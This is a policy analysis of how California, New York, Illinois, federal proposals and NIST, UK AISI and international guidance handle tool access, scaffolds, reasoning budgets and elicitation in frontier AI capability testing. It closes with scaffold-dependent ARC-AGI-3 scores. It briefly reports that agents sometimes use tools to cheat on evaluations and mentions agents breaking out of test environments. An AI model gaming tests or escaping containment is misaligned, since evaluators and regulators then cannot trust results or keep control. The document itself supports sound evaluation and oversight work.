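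### What SB 53 leaves unmentioned

The act covers related subjects but does not mention a model's tools, its scaffold or the computing power it uses while answering.

| Subject | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Tool access | Nothing |
| Scaffolding | Nothing by name; "combination with other software" appears in the definitions of deployment and catastrophic risk |
| Elicitation | No duty; "elicit" appears only in the definition of a critical safety incident, which leaves out deception during a test designed to provoke it |
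| Test-time compute | Nothing; the 10²⁶ threshold counts training |
| Changes after training | The developer's own fine-tuning and other material modifications count towards the threshold; a "substantially modified" version needs a new report |

The act's definition of deployment shows that the legislature expected customers to build on these models, but no testing requirement in the act reflects that expectation. A developer must publish its report when it offers the model to a bank that will write its own scaffold, but the act does not require the developer to assess the model with a similar scaffold.

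Courts must construe SB 53 "liberally" to carry out its purposes, which is similar to reading the Code in light of its purpose. The effect is likely to differ, because a weak test defeats the Code's purpose, while SB 53's declared aim is "to create more transparency". A liberal reading of SB 53 would more naturally lead to fuller public descriptions of tests than to stronger tests.

From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three definitions in the statute: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It could propose a measure other than training compute, which would change who has to publish, but the required review does not cover testing methods.

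### SB 1047 and its definition of post-training modification

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was more explicit, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, a year before he signed SB 53. The version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines a "post-training modification" as a change to a model's capabilities "by any means". Its examples include fine-tuning, "providing the model with access to tools or data", removing safeguards, and combining the model with other software or integrating it into that software.

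The browser the coding assistant's developer adds, the scaffold a bank writes and the skill the agent installs for itself all fit this definition. The examples do not include a longer reasoning budget, but it might still qualify under the words "by any means" if a court accepted that letting a model think for longer modifies its capabilities.

The bill required a developer to write a safety protocol before training began, describing in detail "how the testing procedure assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". The procedure also had to evaluate "covered model derivatives" with reasonable care, which included a copy of the model "combined with other software". A developer that tested only the bare model would have struggled to explain how it met either requirement.

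Three further duties gave the protocol more weight than a published description has under SB 53. The developer had to assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also had to keep enough detail about its tests for third parties to repeat them, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Earlier drafts came even closer to the European approach. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 Wiener SJUD Analysis* describes a version in which a "hazardous capability" counted even if it appeared only after fine-tuning and other modifications by "third-party experts". This is somewhat like the Code's duty to match the skill of likely attackers, since it specifies whose abilities the developer must consider. The same early approach exempted developers from some duties if they could show that a model would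 not come close to a hazardous capability. In a draft before the California Legislature, developers making that claim had to allow for a "reasonable margin for safety" and for possible later modifications.

The exemption was removed, and the standard of proof became softer. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) recommended removing the exemption. At that stage the protocol had to identify tests sufficient to give "reasonable assurance" that the model and its derivatives posed no unreasonable risk. The later text required a procedure that "takes reasonable care" to find out whether they did. Because this standard concerns the developer's effort rather than how convincing the result is, a developer could meet it and still be quite uncertain about its model.

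The committee's staff rejected the charge that the bill was onerous. They pointed out that it covered only models costing more than $100 million in computing power to train, and that its risk assessments broadly matched procedures "these developers already claim to implement". Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet still opposed it. The staff's argument is fairly strong for tools, because a company that already tests its agents with tools could describe those tests with little extra work. It is weaker for derivatives that outsiders create, which a developer may not be able to foresee before training starts.

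Even SB 1047 did not specify a test configuration. It listed no tools and set no number of attempts, so two developers could have taken "reasonable care" with very different scaffolds. Its advantage over SB 53 was that it would have required developers to address tools and post-release enhancements in some way.

### The testing clause that New York repealed

New York's legislature did pass a clause of this kind. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first RAISE Act, required a large developer to adopt a safety and security protocol before releasing a frontier model. The protocol had to describe in detail the testing procedure for evaluating whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to cover whether someone could increase that risk by changing the model or its setting, including cases where the model might "be executed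 with increased computational resources" or "be combined with other software".

The first phrase is the clearest reference to test-time compute in any of these American texts. In the hospital scenario, a developer would have needed a procedure for finding out whether a larger compute budget could make a model that had failed the task dangerous, and a second configuration to test what a scaffold added. The clause let the developer choose the size of the budget and the software. But a protocol that described only a single attempt by a model without a scaffold would have had an obvious gap. The Attorney General could have checked for that gap by obtaining the protocol, redacted only where federal law required.

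As in SB 1047, developers had to keep records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests, and could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, argued for urgency partly from developers' own findings. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* cites OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat. A better scaffold or a larger budget could give such a model that ability, so the testing clause fitted his argument.

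As first introduced in the New York State Senate, the bill also included a useful requirement that the protocol be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The version that passed required only that the protocol enable the developer or a third party to comply with the act.

Hochul signed the act on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the agreed text reduced developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the entire first version with an article modelled on SB 53.

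The amended act drops the testing clause, the duty to keep replicable test records, and the ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk. "Other software" remains only where California's law has it, in the definition of deployment and in the exclusion from catastrophic risk. The amended act does not mention running a model with more computing power.

The amendments weakened some provisions but strengthened others. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that they removed language about harm being a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which had made it harder to attribute harm to a developer when another person intervened. They also lowered the death or serious injury threshold from at least 100 people to more than 50.

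New York also differs from California in two ways that could matter for testing. First, New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A regulator could argue that a detailed description of a capability assessment must state which tools the model had. Second, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules, including additional reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points to the department's record as a leading cybersecurity regulator. The office might require every transparency report to list the scaffold, tools, attempts and budget behind each result, but its authority to require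 a stronger test is less obvious.

One condition in Hochul's approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge in an incident report when an unaffiliated third party had modified the model. This is sensible for a bank's private scaffold, which the developer may never have seen, but the reporting section of the amended act does not include it.

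### What Illinois auditors check

Illinois kept the Californian framework and added a yearly independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

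The auditor verifies compliance. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed act, requires the audit report to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviation, recommend ways to improve compliance and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the audit's method and disclose any conflicts of interest.

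The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. It is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

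Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give the model ten attempts at each hospital task, with a command line. The auditor could find from the logs that the testers made only three attempts, or that the command line was broken for half of the runs, a valuable discovery that an outsider with only the transparency report could not make. But if the logs show ten proper attempts, the developer has kept its promise. The bill does not require the auditor to try a hundred, build a better scaffold or decide whether ten was reasonable.

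The section under audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could arguably report a deviation if the developer had presented a score from one plain prompt as the limit of the model's ability. The bill gives the auditor no independent standard of elicitation, so the finding would depend on how strongly the developer had worded its claim.

Two California bills from 2025 also addressed who should check AI models. SB 813 proposed letting private organisations certify them, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

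### The federal level

The threshold in these state laws has a federal precedent in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require extensive reports from developers of models above a training-compute threshold. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's.

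Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four ways a model could become more capable without triggering rules based on compute thresholds. A developer might fine-tune an existing model, reuse one model to train another, expand a trained model, or spend more test-time compute. The state laws close only part of this gap because they don't count test-time compute.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects more broadly to rules that target individual models. Powerful systems now combine several models and "scaffold" them with other software and hardware, so a rule about one model can miss where the capability comes from. This criticism partly applies to SB 53. The law places the framework duty on the company, which could choose to assess its products as whole systems, but the size threshold and the risk definition both refer to a single frontier model.

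Federal policy since 2025 has relied on voluntary measures. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes official support for a voluntary review of new models before release. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, so courts have no testing standard to enforce under it. Another of Trump's executive orders directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine warns that both the California and New York acts could conflict with this policy.

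Most of the several proposals before Congress resemble the state laws. Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July 2026 and classes it as a testing requirement. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the act's definition of a critical safety incident would include a loss of control even if it caused no harm. On that reading, an agent that broke out of its test environment might trigger a report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, largely adopts the states' definitions and would allow penalties of up to $1 million per day.

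The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would instead have the government run the tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Energy would have to start standardised and sometimes classified evaluations within 90 days of enactment. LegiSletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises one requirement as adversarial testing that matches or exceeds real-world jailbreaking techniques, which are tricks for getting a model past its refusals. This sets a minimum strength for the testing, much like the Code's duty to match the attackers in a scenario. However, it concerns the model's refusals more than its tools, and a tester could meet it in an ordinary chat window.

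### The case for disclosure and the problem of weak methods

The findings at the start of SB 53 help explain why the California Legislature chose disclosure. They state that the frontier of AI is "rapidly evolving" and that policy should "leverage industry expertise". Developers' staff usually know more about eliciting their models' capabilities than a legislative committee does, and a prescribed scaffold would soon be out of date. The European drafters had the same worry and wrote a standard that changes as the field advances, whereas California lets each company set its own standard and requires the company to publish it.

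Publication was also a realistic next step because the major developers had already begun to write safety frameworks voluntarily, though the legislature found their reporting neither consistent nor sufficient. A legal duty covers companies that would rather not disclose, and it lets researchers, customers and competitors compare frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around publishing and implementing such frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Companies that operate nationwide also benefit from preparing a single set of documents, and supporters of the amended New York act praised it for creating a "unified benchmark".

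SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. For example, if a developer's framework promised to leave tools on during testing, a tester who saw a manager switch them off to get a lower score would be protected in reporting it.

The objection is that a developer can comply by disclosing a weak method and following it. Suppose a company, following its framework, tests for autonomous cyberattacks with one plain prompt per task, no tools and a single attempt. The model fails every task. The company publishes a summary of the result, releases the model to customers who connect it to command lines, and revises nothing until the next annual review. This test would almost certainly fall short under the Code, since it matches neither a capable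 attacker nor the expected use, but it is hard to name a duty under SB 53 that the company has broken.

The act doesn't require a company to publish such an embarrassing sentence, and probably none would, as supporters might point out. A framework could describe the same test as "a suite of automated cyber evaluations" and give critics nothing to attack. New York's demand for detail makes this evasion harder, at least if the new office insists on detail.

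The ban on misleading statements is a better answer. A developer that relied on that test to declare its model incapable of a cyberattack would take a serious legal risk, although the law exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A cautious developer would instead write, accurately, that the model had not reached the threshold in the company's tests. The legislature seems to have recognised the limits of disclosure, because it wrote in its findings that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

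The penalties may even make the descriptions vaguer. A company that promises a hundred attempts with a network scanner breaks its framework if it makes eighty, but an official could not easily prove that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate elicitation". The more precise company therefore takes on more legal risk, and in Illinois it will also give its auditor more to find fault with. A rule requiring every large developer to report the same details of its test configuration would remove much of this disadvantage, and New York's office could probably adopt one without new legislation.

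## The institutes' approach: voluntary guidance on how to test

Government institutes test advanced models and publish voluntary guidance for others who do the same. The institutes write for the people who run the tests, so their guidance covers scaffolds, budgets and scoring in more detail than the Code or the American statutes do.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's list of the centre's news. Its main guidance on misuse was published before the change.

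### NIST AI 800-1: matching a capable misuser

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft of NIST AI 800-1. It covers deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models to harm public safety, but not accidents. It has seven objectives, from identifying risks to disclosing how the developer manages them, and suggests practices for each. Developers can use other practices, but NIST suggests they explain why those work at least as well.

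Before training, the developer writes *threat profiles*. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. One capability can appear in several profiles. NIST's example is automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a nation state might use in different ways.

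Before a model exists, the developer has to forecast its capabilities. NIST suggests looking at *proxy models*, models already in use that probably have similar capabilities. Evidence about them should include how often people misuse them and how useful they are for real tasks that could cause harm. A developer who follows this advice would probably learn which scaffolds people already attach to such models.

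Practice 4.1 covers elicitation. NIST advises developers to test during training, after training and once the model is part of a downstream product. They can start with cheap automated tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and move to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. In all these tests, they should "maximize model performance" by adjusting prompts, improving the scaffold, fine-tuning the model or using other means. A cheap test with one plain prompt would therefore be poor evidence that the model lacks the capability.

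NIST also expects that attackers will sometimes have more resources than testers, and it advises testers to account for this gap when they interpret the results. In the hospital scenario, a team might spend two weeks on a scaffold and get the model through four of the ten steps of the break-in, while the criminal group might have several months. On NIST's advice, the team should not treat four steps as the model's limit, but there is no formula for how much to add.

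Practice 4.2 offers more practical help on *red teams*, the testers who act as attackers and try to get past a model's safeguards. The developer should compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's. If the red team has less, the developer can give it extra access to the model or divide a complex task into smaller ones. For the hospital, this could mean giving the team a working login and testing only whether the model can get from there to the patient records.

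NIST adds that any substitute task must be at least as easy as causing the real harm, because a model that fails a harder task might still be able to cause that harm. The team should also consider each level of access an attacker might have, from ordinary use via the developer's servers to possession of the weights, and find the lowest level at which the attack works.

The Code requires testers to at least match the attacker, while NIST treats this as a goal that they will sometimes miss. It explains that an organisation may lack the time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge that a malicious group has, and that a realistic simulation may be too dangerous or unethical to run. This is a fair description of the problem, especially for biological weapons, but a developer could also use it to excuse a small testing budget, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the developer's reasons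 are valid.

### What NIST AI 800-1 contains on later improvements

NIST deals with later improvements mainly through a *margin of safety*. Under Practice 5.3, a developer should consider leaving a buffer between the risk it estimates and the risk it expects in the real world, partly because attackers may keep learning how to "misuse or augment the model after it is deployed". The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain.

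The margin covers scaffolds that third parties write after release, which nobody could have tested beforehand. Suppose the model completes four of the ten steps today and the developer would consider eight unacceptable. The developer could release it if better scaffolds seem unlikely to add four more steps. NIST does not suggest how large the margin should be or what period it should cover, so two developers with the same result could disagree about whether four steps are enough.

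A developer can also release a model gradually. NIST suggests offering it through the developer's own servers before publishing the weights, because published weights are very hard to withdraw. This gives the developer time to see what customers build while it can still restrict access.

A company that adapts a model, such as a bank that writes a private scaffold, should start from the information the original developer shares and then manage the risks that come from its own product. This is sensible because the bank knows which payment systems its assistant can reach and the developer probably doesn't. The approach depends on the developer sharing enough information.

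NIST has not finished the document. The comment period for the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), and NIST's news list contained no final version in June 2026. Within days of the draft's release, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had directed NIST to write this kind of guidance. NIST also cited the National AI Initiative Act as a basis for the draft, and the guidance was always voluntary, so developers can still use it, though they can't claim to be following a settled national standard.

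### NIST AI 800-2: designing and reporting an agent test

The second NIST document is narrower. It covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software scores, and it includes agents. NIST divides the document into parts on choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists four principles for designing a test protocol: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation (NIST's term for elicitation).

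These principles quickly conflict in evaluations of agents. Giving two models the same scaffold seems a fair way to compare them, but one may work badly with it. Optimising performance would require a separate scaffold for each model. External validity would favour the scaffold that customers use, which may be neither the shared scaffold nor an optimised one, and building all three kinds may cost too much. The evaluator has to choose based on the objective of the evaluation, which is why defining that objective is the first practice in the draft. According to Princeton University, the draft notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on a model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average.

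Several of the practical settings concern agents. The Box Commons, a small organisation that wants independent credentials for AI agents, praises the draft in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) for treating the scaffold as part of the protocol. It also welcomes the guidance on when to stop an open-ended task and on budgets, which an evaluator can set in time, money or *tokens* (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

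*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a cybersecurity test that shows what a record of these settings can look like. The agent had to find a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves it has solved the task. The last column adds examples of how other choices could matter.

| Setting | What the testers used | What another choice could change |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Python, a command line, two programs for analysing compiled software, and a tool for submitting the flag | Without the analysis programs, the agent might have to write its own |
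| Environment | An isolated Linux machine | With internet access, the agent might find a published solution |
| Budget | 2.5 million tokens per attempt | A larger budget could let a slow attempt finish |
| When to stop | Correct flag, full context or exhausted budget | A scaffold that summarised earlier steps could continue after the context would have filled |
| Submissions | No limit | A limit of one would rule out repeated guesses |

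CAISI considers whether to allow internet access an especially consequential choice because a model may find the answers online, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. NIST has also reported that agents sometimes use their tools to cheat. But cutting off the internet makes the test less realistic for an assistant that normally searches for skills and installs them. An evaluator could put a dated copy of a skill library inside the test environment, which would let the agent install skills without giving it the answers. The result would then hold for the library as it was on that date.

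Smith describes advice to report a confidence interval or standard error with each score and to avoid claims that go beyond the test. According to Princeton University, the draft also suggests considering results for individual tasks alongside the average, and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. If the model solved 12 of 40 hospital tasks, for example, a careful report would give a success rate of 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 14 percentage points either way, and name the scaffold and budget used. The test would not support the much broader claim that the model cannot break into hospitals.

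NIST had not announced a final version of this document by June 2026 either. In August, NIST (2026) opened another draft, NIST AI 200-2, for comment.

### UK AISI's protocol: elicitation as an experiment

UK AISI has a protocol for doing elicitation by experiment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science draws on this protocol in its July 2026 guide and refers evaluators to it for more detail.

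The evaluator first reads the model's answers to a handful of tasks closely, looking for problems. For example, the model may misunderstand the instructions or put a correct answer in a format that the scoring program rejects. The evaluator then uses a larger group of tasks to try changes such as clearer instructions, a different format or more reasoning effort. People can do this by hand or have another model suggest better prompts. After choosing the final settings, the evaluator tests the model on tasks that were not used to choose them and reports only that score.

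At every step, the evaluator should record what changed, why, and with what effect, including for settings it later rejected. This lets outsiders judge the effort. The Code has no rule for when elicitation can stop, but the AI Office could at least use such a log to see whether scores had levelled off or were still rising when the work ended.

### The Network: fitting elicitation to the purpose

The Network wrote its guide for outside evaluators, who often have to test models they didn't build, on small budgets. Its main advice is to decide what the test is for and then match the level of elicitation to that purpose.

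This affects what the evaluator should hold constant. The Network separates the scoring of answers from the way the model produces them. Evaluators should always score every model with the same criteria and the same grader, because otherwise a difference in scores might come only from the marking. The choice of prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose one model works best with a long checklist and another with a short instruction. A company that wants to swap one for the other inside an existing product should give both the product's own prompt. An evaluator who wants to know which model could help an attacker more should give each the prompt that suits it best.

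The evaluator must also decide how to combine repeated attempts. A measure called *pass@k* counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. An average across attempts shows how often the model succeeds, and a majority vote shows which answer it gives most. If an agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts works is over 99 per cent, but the chance that all five work is about 17 per cent. An attacker who can keep trying may care only about the first figure, while the second matters more to a bank that needs five payments to go through correctly.

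Evaluators should also report the reasoning effort and any attempts to get around the model's safeguards. They should expect some variation they can't remove. Even with the randomness setting at zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, for instance because of how the provider groups requests on its servers.

A model may also perform badly because the company running it has set it up wrongly. The Network suggests trying a few tasks first, comparing the scores with the developer's published results, and investigating any large difference. An outside evaluator can use this check to catch one kind of under-elicitation with little effort before running the full evaluation.

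The Network does not settle whether a test run with less computing power still counts as good practice, or which steps an evaluator should keep when it lacks the resources for all of them. These are among the hardest practical questions, and for a small organisation they may be the most important in the guide.

### The three-way split, with 100 tasks

The Network's most specific advice is on how to divide up the tasks. As a starting point, it recommends two to five tasks for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. The three groups must not overlap, and the evaluator should not look at the final group while tuning.

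An evaluator with a benchmark of 100 hospital network tasks could use 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score. On the 4 exploratory tasks, the evaluator might find that the scaffold cuts off long error messages. The evaluator would fix this, try different prompts and tools on the 72 tuning tasks, and then run the best combination on the 24 final tasks.

The final group keeps lucky results from inflating the score. Suppose twenty prompts each have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the evaluator tries them all on the same 24 tasks it will use for the final score. If their results varied independently, the best prompt would score about 69 per cent on average by chance. The results would usually be closer together because every prompt faces the same tasks, but choosing the best one would still make the score too high. Running the chosen prompt on new tasks removes that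 error.

The drawback is a less precise score. If the model solves 12 of the 24 final tasks, it scores 50 per cent, with a standard error of the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 24, or about 10 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent interval extends about twice that far on either side, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

This matters when a decision depends on the result. If the developer's level of concern is 60 per cent, a score of 50 per cent doesn't show that the model is below it. Comparing two models is just as difficult, because a second model that solved 16 of the same 24 tasks might have scored higher by chance. Repeating each task would reduce the noise from the model's randomness, but the evaluator would still have only 24 different tasks.

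The split works much better with more tasks. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning groups usually matters more. With 1,000 tasks, an evaluator could still use 4 for exploration and 72 for tuning, and keep 924 for the final score, which would narrow the interval to about 3 points either way. But few evaluators will have 1,000 realistic tasks for an agent, because each one may need its own simulated network and a long run, so the split is least suited to the tests that rely most on scaffolds and tools.

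### Agents are outside the Network's guide

The Network says many of its practices also apply to testing agents, but it leaves these tests out because they raise extra problems with reliability, scaffold design and setting up the isolated test environment. It refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2, an example protocol from METR (a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do), and academic papers by Rabanser and colleagues on agent reliability and by Zhu and colleagues on building agent benchmarks.

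An evaluator testing the hospital scenario therefore gets advice from the Network on prompts, reasoning effort and data splits, but has to look elsewhere for how to build the scaffold or choose the tools. Its other sources will include an unfinished draft from NIST in the United States and the paper by Rabanser and colleagues. Princeton University based its request that NIST change the draft on that paper.

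The guide also leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people, all of which could be part of a full assessment of the hospital scenario. The Network presents automated tests as one layer among several and may cover the other areas later, and it was probably right to start with the tests that new evaluators are most likely to run. But because ten members backed the guide, it could have had more authority on agents than any of the sources it refers to.

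### Testing before release

The institutes also test models directly, which gives them experience they can use in their guidance. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. According to NIST's news list, the institute also tested models jointly with UK AISI before their release, and President Trump later tasked CAISI with working with leading American developers.

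For a closed model, this kind of testing depends on what the developer agrees to provide. The institute needs enough time, a version with few or no safeguards, and permission to connect its own scaffold and tools. Without these, even a skilled team can't follow NIST's advice on matching an attacker. Access after release is also valuable because the institute can test the model again when the developer adds a browser or a longer reasoning budget. UK AISI also has no legal power to make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

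A model is easier to test once its weights are public, because evaluators can download it, fine-tune it and build a scaffold around it, but by then attackers can do the same. CAISI evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

CAISI also supports testing at a later stage, when agencies purchase AI. It does this through an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government. As a customer, the government would not need a new law to ask for a test of the complete product, including its tools, though it may not ask for one.

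### The case for voluntary guidance, and its critics

The institutes mainly argue that the science is too young for fixed rules. NIST describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", and NIST AI 800-2 aims both to help develop them and to encourage their adoption. In the misuse draft, NIST expects new practices to appear and accepts that some of its own won't suit every case. If a recommended scaffold or data split proves flawed, an institute can change its advice without new legislation. In the meantime, evaluators can try something better without breaking the law.

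The first revision of NIST AI 800-1 shows this working fairly well. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and the second six months later. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits feedback from more than 70 experts and lists what changed. The second draft adds three appendices, one on measuring misuse risk, one on cyber risks, and one on chemical and biological risks. It also gives more advice for open models and for companies other than the original developer, and puts more emphasis on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools.

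Some requests had more visible effect than others. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues wanted developers to validate their tests and risk estimates, and to do more about risks from downstream development. The second draft includes advice to compare test results with how similar models perform in the real world, and a section on the duties of downstream companies. Schuett and colleagues also asked for post-release monitoring to account for AI agents. The monitoring advice under Practice 6.1 still doesn't mention them, which is a pity, because a run of harmless-looking tool calls can be harder to recognise as misuse than a single dangerous question.

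The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, called the second draft "a marked improvement" but still wanted more independent experts involved. It also warned that vague documentation often fails to serve its purpose, and asked NIST to explain what each document is for. This would help with documenting scaffolds, because different readers need different details. A laboratory repeating a test needs every setting, while a hospital manager deciding whether to buy an assistant mainly needs to know whether the test resembled the product.

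The most detailed comments on NIST AI 800-2 come from Princeton University researchers, who tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults, such as a service timing out, but failed when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The researchers want reliability to become a fifth design principle, with repeated runs as a basic requirement. They call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

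This argument is strong for products that act without supervision. It matters less for misuse tests, where an unreliable agent can still be dangerous if the attacker can make many attempts. But repeated runs would help in both cases, because the same five results give an average and a pass@5 score. The researchers also want reports to show how severe the failures were, which an average hides.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), co-signed by 17 other groups, argues that automated tests aren't enough in areas such as housing and employment. The alliance used the draft guidance to test for racial bias in models that recommended homes to buyers. People who checked the raw data found invented facts and faults in the prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The letter asks for human review, red teams,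 field tests and monitoring after release.

NFHA also found that its test could break at any time because it used a second model as a judge, and the provider could withdraw that model. To compare an assistant before and after an upgrade, an evaluator therefore has to preserve the judge model as well as the scaffold, or at least plan for a replacement.

The Box Commons points out that the draft treats evaluation as a single event, with no guidance on how often to repeat it or what should trigger a new test, although models receive updates and scaffolds keep changing. This is the criticism most relevant to later enhancements. The draft's advice on recording settings would help someone notice that a product no longer matches the one tested, but not judge whether the change is large enough to matter.

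NIST doesn't plan to publish these comments and has not published a reply, so commenters can't tell which of their suggestions it has rejected and which it hasn't dealt with yet. It had already conceded part of NFHA's point when it released the draft, acknowledging that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and saying it expected to write guidance on other kinds of test. NIST has also published separate work on what happens after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, draws on workshops and existing research to describe current practice and its difficulties.

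Slow revision weakens the case for voluntary guidance, which is supposed to have the advantage of being quick to change. It also limits how far the law can rely on the documents. California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks, so a developer that promised to follow a finished NIST document on elicitation could face a penalty for breaking that promise. While only drafts exist, a developer can reasonably say that there is no national standard on elicitation to incorporate.

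## How much tools, scaffolds and budgets change the result

Experiments from 2026 found that tools, scaffolds and budgets changed results for the same model by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points, depending on the task and on what the testers changed. If these effects were always small, light rules on testing would be enough. A developer could test in almost any sensible setup, and a short public summary of the score would give readers most of what they needed.

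### One model on two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The player works out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses.

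The Standard scaffold gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by *compaction*, which replaces earlier material with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs at six levels of reasoning effort.

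| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

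The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both scaffolds run at maximum effort. Reasoning effort changed the score greatly on the Standard scaffold and barely at all with the Provider Adapter, so a tester who studied effort on only one scaffold would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The higher-scoring scaffold also cost less at every setting.

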